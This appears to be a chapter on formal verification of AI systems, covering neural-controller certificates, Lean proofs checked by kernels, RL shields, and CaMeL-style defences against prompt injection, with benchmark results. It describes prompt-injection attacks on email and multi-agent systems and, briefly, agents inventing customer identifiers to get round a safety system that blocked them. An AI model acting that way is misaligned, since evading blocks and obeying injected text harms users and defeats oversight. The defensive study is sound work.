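Following every flight second by second is expensive. Control engineers have an older method that needs to look only one step ahead. Imagine a ball in a bowl with some friction. Its energy keeps falling until it rests at the bottom, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. A Lyapunov function V plays the role of the energy. It assigns a number to each state x, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller ensures that

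V(next state) < V(x)

for every state in the region where V is below some level c, apart from the target itself, then the system can never leave that region. With mild further conditions, it must also approach the target. A statement about one step has become a guarantee for all time.

This fits neural network verifiers well. Engineers can train one network as the controller and another as V, then combine them with a model of the physics into a single network that takes the state as input. The verifier then has to prove that the inequality holds throughout the region. One of the 2026 benchmarks does this for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six dimensions, two for position, one for tilt, and a speed for each. The region is given as 80 randomly chosen ring-shaped pieces. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool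 proved any. A year earlier, the developers of α,β-CROWN had reported that a new way of discarding parts of the region already known to be safe more than halved the running time on such problems.

A barrier certificate works similarly but only keeps the system out of danger, without steering it to a target. It marks out a set of states and requires proof that no state in the set breaks the safety rule and that the next state after any state in the set is also in the set. Another benchmark collects neural certificates of this general type for common control tasks with two to six state dimensions. Each task has one certificate from initial training and one with further tuning. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 12 certificates, proving six and refuting six. Unlike most benchmarks, this one covers the entire state space of each task, not just small regions around test cases.

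Both kinds of proof depend on the model of the physics. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof applies to the approximation. It doesn't cover a gust of wind or a worn propeller unless the engineers prove the inequality with some margin. The number of dimensions also limits these proofs. Cutting each of six state variables into 100 intervals gives a trillion cells. Branch and bound uses far fewer, but a walking robot with dozens of joints is still much harder to verify than a drone moving in two dimensions.

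### A trained network without exceptions

Under reading B, every learned model errs somewhere. ACAS Xu gives this some support if an error is any departure from the rule the network was meant to learn, because at least one network's advice differed from the table. But B is false for errors that violate a stated property. Gradient descent trained 42 of these networks on a finite set of examples, and each satisfies property 3 on every one of the infinitely many inputs in the property's region. If the verifier is sound, this guarantee has no failure probability and still holds if the aircraft meets different kinds of encounters.

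The ACAS Xu results do not affect Reading C, that nobody can know this from examples alone, because the verifiers use the network's weights. For an agent that steers, brakes or flies by itself, the useful guarantees are closed-loop ones. So far, these exist for small controllers with a few inputs and physics that engineers can write as equations.

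## Proofs written by language models and checked by a small program

For some tasks, a large language model can supply a proof with its answer, and a short ordinary program can check the proof. Nobody then has to analyse the model's weights, which nobody can yet do the way verifiers analyse ACAS Xu. An answer that passes is as reliable as the checking program and the statement it checked, however unreliable the model is. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is why proof writing suits language models so well. If a model hallucinates a proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

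### What a proof kernel does

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. This line is a complete theorem with its proof:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The statement before the `:=` is that a + b equals b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The proof comes after it and here just cites a theorem from Lean's library.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean treats every statement as a type, like the types other languages have for whole numbers and text, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of whatever follows the `:=` and compares it with the statement. In this example they match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If someone changes both plus signs in the statement to minus signs, they no longer match and the kernel rejects the line. The kernel checks the library theorem's own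 proof, which uses induction, in the same way. These proofs ultimately rest on a few axioms, and as the Ethereum Foundation notes, the kernel accepts an axiom without proof. Anyone relying on a theorem should therefore check which axioms it uses.

That one line covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and the kernel applies the same rules to it whether a mathematician, a language model or a random text generator wrote it. Repeated attempts don't weaken the result either, as they do when developers try many versions of a model on one test set. A wrong proof can't get past a correct kernel by luck, so a model may fail a million times before it succeeds. (If the kernel has a bug, a million attempts are a good way to hit it.)

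The model isn't guaranteed to find a proof. Some true statements have none, and many others have proofs that are too hard to find. The system then has to abstain, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false. The system can also look for a disproof. According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof generated candidate answers, tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and learned from the proofs that passed.

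### Checking one answer at a time

The idea is older than language models. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed that a program should come with a checker that tests each answer as the program produces it. Suppose program P is meant to compute a function f. On any input x, the checker must do two things, each with high probability:

- accept, if P is correct on every input
- reject, if P(x) differs from f(x)

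If P is right on x but wrong somewhere else, the checker may do either.

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check whether the product of two tables of numbers (matrices) A and B is C. With 1,000 rows and columns in each table, ordinary multiplication takes about a billion steps. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C is wrong in column j, flipping the j-th entry of r changes the difference between the two sides. So of any two lists that differ only in that entry, at most one can make the two sides equal, and each check catches the error with probability at least one half. After 20 independent checks, any given wrong C passes with probability less than one in a million.

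Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, who came up with Bob and his algebra question, applied this to learned models in 2024. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. Asked about 84 and 30, a model answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide the left side, so it must also divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. Beyond this, the checker does not need a method for finding common divisors.

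The checker gives a worst-case guarantee that each answer it accepts is right. This guarantee holds with certainty here and with high probability in general. The rate at which the model produces right answers that the checker accepts is only an average over inputs from a stated source. If Bob's teacher switches to harder problems, Bob may get far fewer answers, but the ones he gets will still be right.

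Nobody can know from examples alone that this model makes no mistakes, so reading C still holds. But a user who acts only on checked answers doesn't need to know whether the model makes mistakes.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents translate a simplified version of the proof into Lean. The agents finished in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

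The agents made many mistakes. In early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reproduces parts of their reasoning, including several false lemmas. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that a certain case would work, and another agent computed that case and found a counterexample. Errors like this waste time, but they can't end up in the final proof, because a false lemma has no valid proof for the kernel to accept.

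The agents' platform checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it relied on were true, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have looked proved. The team therefore rebuilt everything as a single project, with a build that fails unless the final theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the statement was the intended one and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, written by other programmers in a different language, also accepted the proof.

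The second kernel matters because kernels can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short, bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Anthropic had used versions in that range. Even so, the long proof could be wrong only if it exploited flaws in both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Checking with two kernels is much safer than checking with one, although separately written programs sometimes share mistakes, as Butler and Finelli warned.

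A sceptic doesn't have to read the 13 million lines. The proof defines many advanced objects, some more narrowly than usual. Its "Ribet's theorem", for instance, covers only the special case used in the proof, and the project's documentation warns against citing it as the general theorem. But the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so an unusual definition earlier in the proof can't change what the kernel has confirmed.

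### From tests to theorems

Software engineers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and seeing whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. In each test, a small program called the entry point passes the input to the library.

A test like this already contains most of a specification, since everyone agrees the program shouldn't crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into theorems in a project with the verification company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property, which is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion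 (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines and were checked by the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs show the limits of testing, because the code had already passed an enormous number of random tests.

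The theorems are about compiled machine code, whereas most earlier verification dealt with source code. They therefore don't rely on the compiler being correct, which *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives as a main reason for working on the binary. Bugs can also come from other code that a verified program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, support code that every compiled Lean program needs but that the proof hadn't covered.

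Each theorem holds for only one binary. Claude's proofs are for RISC-V, a processor design that is much less common than the x86 chips in most laptops and servers. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces a different binary, which strictly speaking has no guarantee. If Claude had to patch a library before it could prove anything, the guarantee also doesn't cover the old version that people still have installed.

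A library that never crashes can still produce wrong output. Proving that its output is always correct requires a fuller specification, which sometimes already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved the Linux kernel's zlib code correct against RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind worked on a harder property. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The protocol's design was already well studied, but a coding mistake can make an app insecure even when the design is sound.

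People decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs in four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the result as about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though the announcement's summary says only "over three million". The kernel checks every line of proof, so the strength of the guarantee depends little on the total and mostly on the roughly 26,000 lines that the kernel can't confirm are correct.

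DeepMind also tested its specification by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system produced a checked proof in each case that the altered version was insecure. If the specification had been too weak to rule out these bugs, the agents could have proved that the broken versions met it. Two bugs are a small sample, but more projects should test their specifications this way.

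| Result | Trusted, besides the proof checker | Outside the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The one-line statement, the library definitions it uses, three axioms | The general versions of the famous theorems used on the way |
| No-crash proofs | Models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, a fixed memory budget, the formal meaning of "no crash" | Wrong answers, larger inputs, other entry points, several threads at once, other processors |
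| Signal | About 26,000 lines, including the statement of what "secure" means | Everything but one-to-one sessions and messages in a small test program: the rest of Signal's library, the app, the phone |

The trusted base grows quickly from the first row to the last. Unlike proofs in pure mathematics, proofs about software need a model of the machine. Proofs of secrecy also need a definition of what an attacker can do, and for this kind of encryption they normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the attacker to solve.

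### When the specification is wrong

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof is very easy, and the kernel will accept it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Without that requirement, a system that searches for any program it can prove correct may well return the useless one.

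Experts make such mistakes too. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library known for its formal verification. Most of that verification predates the recent wave of AI-written proofs. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three errors in the part of the library that handles ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys.

The first error was in rounding. The standard requires a function that multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To do this with whole numbers only, programmers add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing, and then drop the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gave 832 where the standard gives 0. The second error was in the specification of encryption, which left out a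 conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial and so added values in different forms. The third was a lemma in a correctness proof, which claimed that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, all fit into a single bit.

In the first two cases the running code was right and the specification was wrong. Checking the proofs should have revealed this at once, since nobody can prove that correct code matches an incorrect specification. But the project's default settings made the proof tool accept the proofs in these modules without checking them, while the documentation listed the modules as verified. A mistake that appears in both the code and the specification is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed even when it is checked. This could happen if one person misread the standard and wrote both.

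Cryspen had written shortly before that no bugs had been found in its verified code. It attributed two earlier vulnerabilities to a fallback for one platform and to an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software complains that this reply ignored four others. The two companies were by then openly quarrelling, so Symbolic Software's account of Cryspen's motives deserves some caution, but anyone can check the rounding error by redoing the arithmetic. In Cryspen's defence, none of the three errors was in the code that runs. But a customer who reads "verified" will assume that someone has checked the proofs. This is a good example of Keles's (2026) complaint, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that people use "formally verified" for many different things.

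### Can models write the specifications?

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. It audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. For each problem, a model reads an English description, writes a formal specification in Lean, and has to prove it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. The model then has to write the program and prove that it is correct.

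The auditors ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents often could not prove the two specifications equivalent because the human-written one was wrong. Of the 161 reference specifications, 80 had arguable errors. The benchmark's creators reviewed all 80 and agreed.

The agents' own specifications looked much better. Depending on the agent, they included at least one valid specification for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. I would not read this as the success rate a user would get, because it counts the best of several runs, and a user wouldn't know which run to trust. In single runs over all the problems, the range was 75.2% to 97.5%. The agents themselves also judged which specifications were valid, although the auditors inspected the strongest agent's work.

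For 13 further problems, the agent's specification differed from the reference because the English description allowed more than one reading, and both readings were defensible. Claude tried to cover the alternatives by writing 290 candidate specifications for 105 problems, but only 15 of them matched the reference. Comparing two specifications can show that they differ, but a person still has to decide which one expresses what the user wanted. The comparison doesn't reveal a mistake that both contain, and it treats any two specifications that no program could satisfy as equivalent.

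These were short, self-contained functions, and the models date from early 2026. Newer models probably do better, but a messaging app is much harder to specify than a textbook exercise. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, two verification engineers, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and to the choice of models and assumptions. The CLEVER audit fits this argument well. When the benchmark came out, the best system solved one of the 161 problems from start to finish. Under the same rules, the audited agents solved up to 59, and the references were the main obstacle to solving more.

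### What a program can check

For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. An ordinary program can check that a flight lands before nine and costs less than $500, that a timetable has no clashes, or that a delivery route visits every address. Checking that the route is the shortest is harder, because the model would have to supply a proof that no shorter route exists, and this proof may be very long.

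For other tasks, nobody has written down what counts as correct. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks its implicit rules, such as an online shop that lets customers use the same voucher twice. This bug doesn't crash the shop, so automated tools rarely detect it, and a theorem that the shop never crashes would still be true. Once somebody writes the rule down, a model can try to prove that the code follows it.

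No one has found a rule for checking whether an email is tactful, a summary is fair, or the breed of a dog in a photograph has been correctly identified. A second model can grade the answers, but then the guarantee is statistical again. Checking claims about the physical world requires a model of that world as well as a rule.

Programming agents are often asked to rewrite an old program to make it faster. The old program is then a complete specification, since it defines the right output for every input. The owner can reject the new version unless it comes with a proof that the two always agree, though a version that passes will also have all of the old one's bugs.

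## Agents confined by fixed rules

A proof checker can safely reject wrong answers after a system produces them, because an answer has no effect until someone uses it. An agent's mistakes are actions, such as sending a payment or driving through a row of cones, so any check has to come before the action. If a separate, ordinary program decides which actions go ahead, engineers can prove properties of the agent's behaviour that hold whatever the learned part does, even if it is badly trained or manipulated. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this for cars with a formula derived by hand. For some other tasks, a computer can work out which actions to permit.

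### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. To learn that an action is disastrous, it normally has to try it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a shield between the agent and its environment, which removes dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. A program calculates the shield in advance from two ingredients:

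- **A safety specification.** This is a rule that something must never happen. It can refer to the past, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".
- **A model of the environment.** The model lists what may happen after each action. It can be crude and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen.

The program treats the problem as a game. One player picks the agent's actions, and the other picks the worst outcome the model allows. The first player wins if the rule is never broken.

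Suppose a robot has to cross this grid without falling into the hole:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | dry | dry | dry |
| Row 2 | start | ice | goal |
| Row 3 | dry | ice | dry |
| Row 4 | dry | hole | dry |

The robot can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. On ice, it may slide one square down instead, whatever it tries to do. The program solves the game backwards:

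1. It marks the hole as lost.
2. It marks every square where each available action might lead to a lost square. On the ice in row 3, the robot may always slide into the hole, so that square is lost.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. The ice in row 2 is lost too, because the robot may slide from there to row 3. All the other squares are dry, and on a dry square the robot can at least stay put.

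The shield permits an action only if every outcome in the model is one of the nine remaining squares, so at the start it rules out moving right. If the robot rarely slides, a learner that optimizes average reward may well take the two-move route across the ice. With the shield, it has to take the four-move route through row 1.

The robot starts on one of the nine squares, always has at least one permitted action, and stays within those squares after any permitted action. It therefore never falls into the hole, whatever the learner chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield forbids only the actions it must. Each forbidden action would, in some environment that fits the model, leave the agent with no later choice that could rule out a violation.

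Their water tank example adds a timing constraint. The tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields:

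| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot in two grid worlds | Some negative rewards | No negative rewards |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes, faster learning |
| Submarine video game | Same performance, rules not enforced | Same performance, no violations |
| Water tank | Found the best policy | Found it much sooner |

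Heavily penalising unsafe actions did not work as well as shielding. In one grid world, an unshielded learner with large penalties never reached the best score. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to calculate, partly because they left out most of the environment. The car's shield, for instance, used only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

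In a grid world, the model of the environment can be exactly right. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates this model automatically from the simulation. For a real kitchen or a company's computer network, somebody has to write the model or learn it from data, and a learned model has its own errors.

### A hundred steps at 99.9%

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps, which is 100 × 0.1% = 10%, however the errors are related. It could be as low as 0.1%, if the same one run in a thousand fails at every step.

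If the errors were independent, the figure would be exactly 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so assuming independence adds very little here. It matters more over 1,000 steps, where the sum reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, while independent errors would leave a 37% chance of success. Independence is a doubtful assumption for an agent, since an early mistake changes the situations it faces later. But 9.5% is still a valid upper bound under the weaker condition that each step fails at most 0.1% of the time when all earlier steps have gone right.

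One way to limit the total risk of a task is to add up the error rates of its steps. To keep the total below 1%, each step would have to succeed 99.99% of the time in a task of 100 steps, and 99.999999% of the time in a task of a million steps. KnowNo, the robot that asks for help, avoids this requirement by calibrating on whole tasks.

With a shield, this risk does not accumulate over moves, because every permitted action preserves the property that was proved. If the robot is on one of the nine squares now, it will be on one of them after a hundred moves or a billion. Barrier certificates for neural controllers rely on the same reasoning. Risk still accumulates for anything the proof assumes. If the robot's sensors report the wrong square once in a thousand moves, the risk of at least one wrong report in a hundred moves is again up to 10%.

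### CaMeL: planning before reading

An assistant that handles email has to read text written by strangers. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, asks what happens if someone emails the assistant and tells it to forward all its owner's emails. A language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and it may obey either. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Developers can train a model to resist it or filter suspicious messages, but neither method guarantees that the next attack will fail.

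Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in 2025 to protect the agent without relying on the model's judgement. It uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no outside data. For "send Julie a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes", it might write this program:

```
notes = find_file("Tuesday's meeting")
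summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("Julie", summary)
```

The other model, here called `reader`, handles the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. So whatever instructions the notes contain, the program still sends one email, to Julie. If a plan contains branches, the data can affect which one runs but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

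A fixed plan doesn't control the contents of each value. If the user asks the agent to send the notes to everyone named in them, whoever wrote the notes chooses the recipients. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as "private data may go only to people who are allowed to read it", and blocks any call that breaks it.

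If CaMeL's interpreter and labels are right, the protection holds for every possible message, however easily the models are fooled. Nobody has proved that they are right, so CaMeL is a good design for a guarantee but doesn't yet have one in the strict sense. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and they found gaps in its tracking. If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, leaving the variable unchanged also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL updates the label only when the change happens. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the tracked part of the program, so information can leak through the failures.

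Garby and colleagues built an agent and proved in Lean that changing the untrusted data can't change the probability of any result labelled as trusted, unless it stops the run from finishing or the program explicitly lifts a restriction. The theorem covers every program in their language, including programs that a model writes during the run. The interpreter in the theorem is also the one that calls the model, which avoids a gap between the proof and the running code. The guarantee still depends on Lean's runtime, where fuzzing has found one bug.

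### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is the standard benchmark for this problem. It gives an agent tools and ordinary tasks, and hides hostile instructions in the data. Garby and colleagues ran its 16 banking tasks three times each without attacks, then repeated them with attacks:

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved without attacks | Successful attacks, completed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
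| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Garby and colleagues' agent | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Garby and colleagues' agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error on the share of tasks solved are more than 18 percentage points either way. The version without policy checks still has a defense, because it separates the plan from the data, and that alone stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark. Adding the policy checks stopped the remaining few but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

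A benchmark contains a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can look for one that isn't on it, so this tradeoff may not be as bad as it looks. In about a third of the task and attack combinations, the tools in the user's own plan could be enough to do the harm, and only the policy checks reliably protect against it.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for all of AgentDojo. CaMeL solved 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. The developers of a competing system ran this test with an adapted version of CaMeL, so it may not show CaMeL at its best. Their own system solved 59 tasks, but a few attacks on it succeeded.

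A strict policy has to refuse some of the lost tasks. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, an untrusted file has to determine a payment. Garby and colleagues let the planning model explicitly approve such a flow before it has seen any data. With Qwen3.7-plus, this raised the number of solved tasks from 30 to 36 of 48. These approvals also explain the two successful attacks on their agent, in which someone had replaced the contents of the file that the user wanted the agent to follow. A label records that a bill came from this file, so a forged bill placed there gets the same label as a real one.

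High security need not always reduce an agent's usefulness this much. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes code in a language whose compiler rejects any program that could send secrets to the wrong place. In 131 trials per model, the system blocked every attempt to extract secrets. It completed 99.2% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90.0% with MiniMax M2.5. The developers designed these tests, but Garby and colleagues note that the system also did well on AgentDojo, where one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials.

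### Chains of agents and packaged skills

A group of agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others and every agent runs CaMeL. Each agent treats whatever its superior sends as a trusted request. If the superior includes text from an outside source in that request, the label marking the text as untrusted is lost, and the next agent's planning model treats the text as an instruction. They prove that, under mild assumptions, control-flow integrity fails in every such hierarchy that has a tool with untrusted output.

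They propose sending instructions and untrusted values separately and keeping the labels attached. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new protocol. The protocol made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

Agents also load "skills", which are packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular job. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, assumes that the model is an arbitrary adversary that may request anything at any time. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. The method then has three parts:

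- An analysis of the scripts, without running them, lists every effect they could have. In Metere's example, a script for summarising web pages also wrote to a folder that the skill had declared only for reading.
- Every request from the model goes through a dispatcher that accepts only declared capabilities.
- A search covers all sequences of requests up to a fixed length, looking for a change to the outside world that is missing from the log.

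Metere argues that together these keep a skill within its declared capabilities if the software running the agent is correct. The formal definition is slightly too strong, because it also covers requests that the dispatcher refuses, and nothing stops an adversarial model from making those. But the argument does support the more important property, that the agent never *uses* an undeclared capability.

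The published code, which is part of Metere's own framework, falls short of the theory. It looks for known patterns in the scripts, so it could miss an effect that a sound analysis would catch. It also tries sequences of requests one by one, which is feasible for ten capabilities and eight requests, where there are about 214 million sequences. For 100 requests, which Metere gives as a typical length, the number of sequences has 105 digits. A logic solver could avoid listing them, but the code doesn't use one.

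### Turning wishes into rules

Most people can't write a policy in temporal logic. Language models can translate for them, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this translation the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were well formed, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For temporal logic, accuracy ranged from 44% to 86%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

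These figures come from older models, and current models probably do much better. But a wrong translation is still hard to notice, because the enforcement program applies any well-formed rule exactly as written, even if the rule is wrong.

The survey also found little evidence about the overhead of enforcing rules on agents. Of six systems that do this, only one had a reported delay in milliseconds, and no study measured how much the checks slowed down a whole task. Systems that check entire plans in advance have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Fixed workflows are easier to check, and one tool checked graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but most agents choose each step as they go.

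Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low certainty, usually because it comes from a single study.

### What rules on actions leave out

A rule can restrict only what the enforcing program can observe. It can limit total spending as well as single payments, if the program keeps a running total. But the program can't determine from a tool call whether an email misleads its reader or a customer deserves a refund. Metere's method also doesn't stop a model from revealing a secret in a chat message to the user, because sending the message uses no restricted capability.

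Safety rules don't make an agent useful either, since an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which two small open models handled customer transactions and a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, they often tried another, for example by inventing customer identifiers.

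Offering an alternative can work better than refusing. One system in the survey makes the model generate a permitted action whenever the model is about to break a rule. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The most serious limit is that the guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right. If the middle square of row 1 is icy too, the shield will send the robot onto it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once the environment does something that the model excludes, the program counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. Engineers can add an emergency stop, but it helps only if the system detects the discrepancy in time.

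Anthropic's September 2026 assessment concerns a false assumption of this kind. People believed that the tests were isolated, but they were connected to the internet. Any guarantee that relied on the isolation, such as a proof that the agent could affect only simulated machines, would have been void from the start.

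## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A shield can keep a robot out of the hole because somebody has listed everything that may happen on the grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems that act in the open world, including systems more capable than people. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

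The learned system can remain a black box, but the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where its builders are unsure, the model should include too many possible effects rather than too few. The specification should reflect a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally through deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider safety guarantees necessary for highly capable systems because testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release.

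### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
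| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
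| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

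Under the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, only verifiers at level 8 or above count as strong. Claude's no-crash proofs would score 9 for verification but only about 3 for specification, since "never crashes" is a limited property that is fairly easy to state. A high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. For example, if a level 9 proof is about a level 1 simulator, which is a black box, nobody would know how well the proof applies to the world.

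One example in the proposal is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. The world model is a set of driving scenarios, with models of the car's parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other people. Experts write some of these models, and others come from data. While the car drives, monitors check whether the assumptions still hold. If they don't, control passes to a backup system that has to meet only a smaller core specification.

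This would improve on a shield that permits everything once its model fails. But if Waymo's cars entered closed lanes because they didn't recognise the construction zone, a monitor that relied on the same perception would not have triggered the backup.

Some other examples are much vaguer. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the goal without making it formal.

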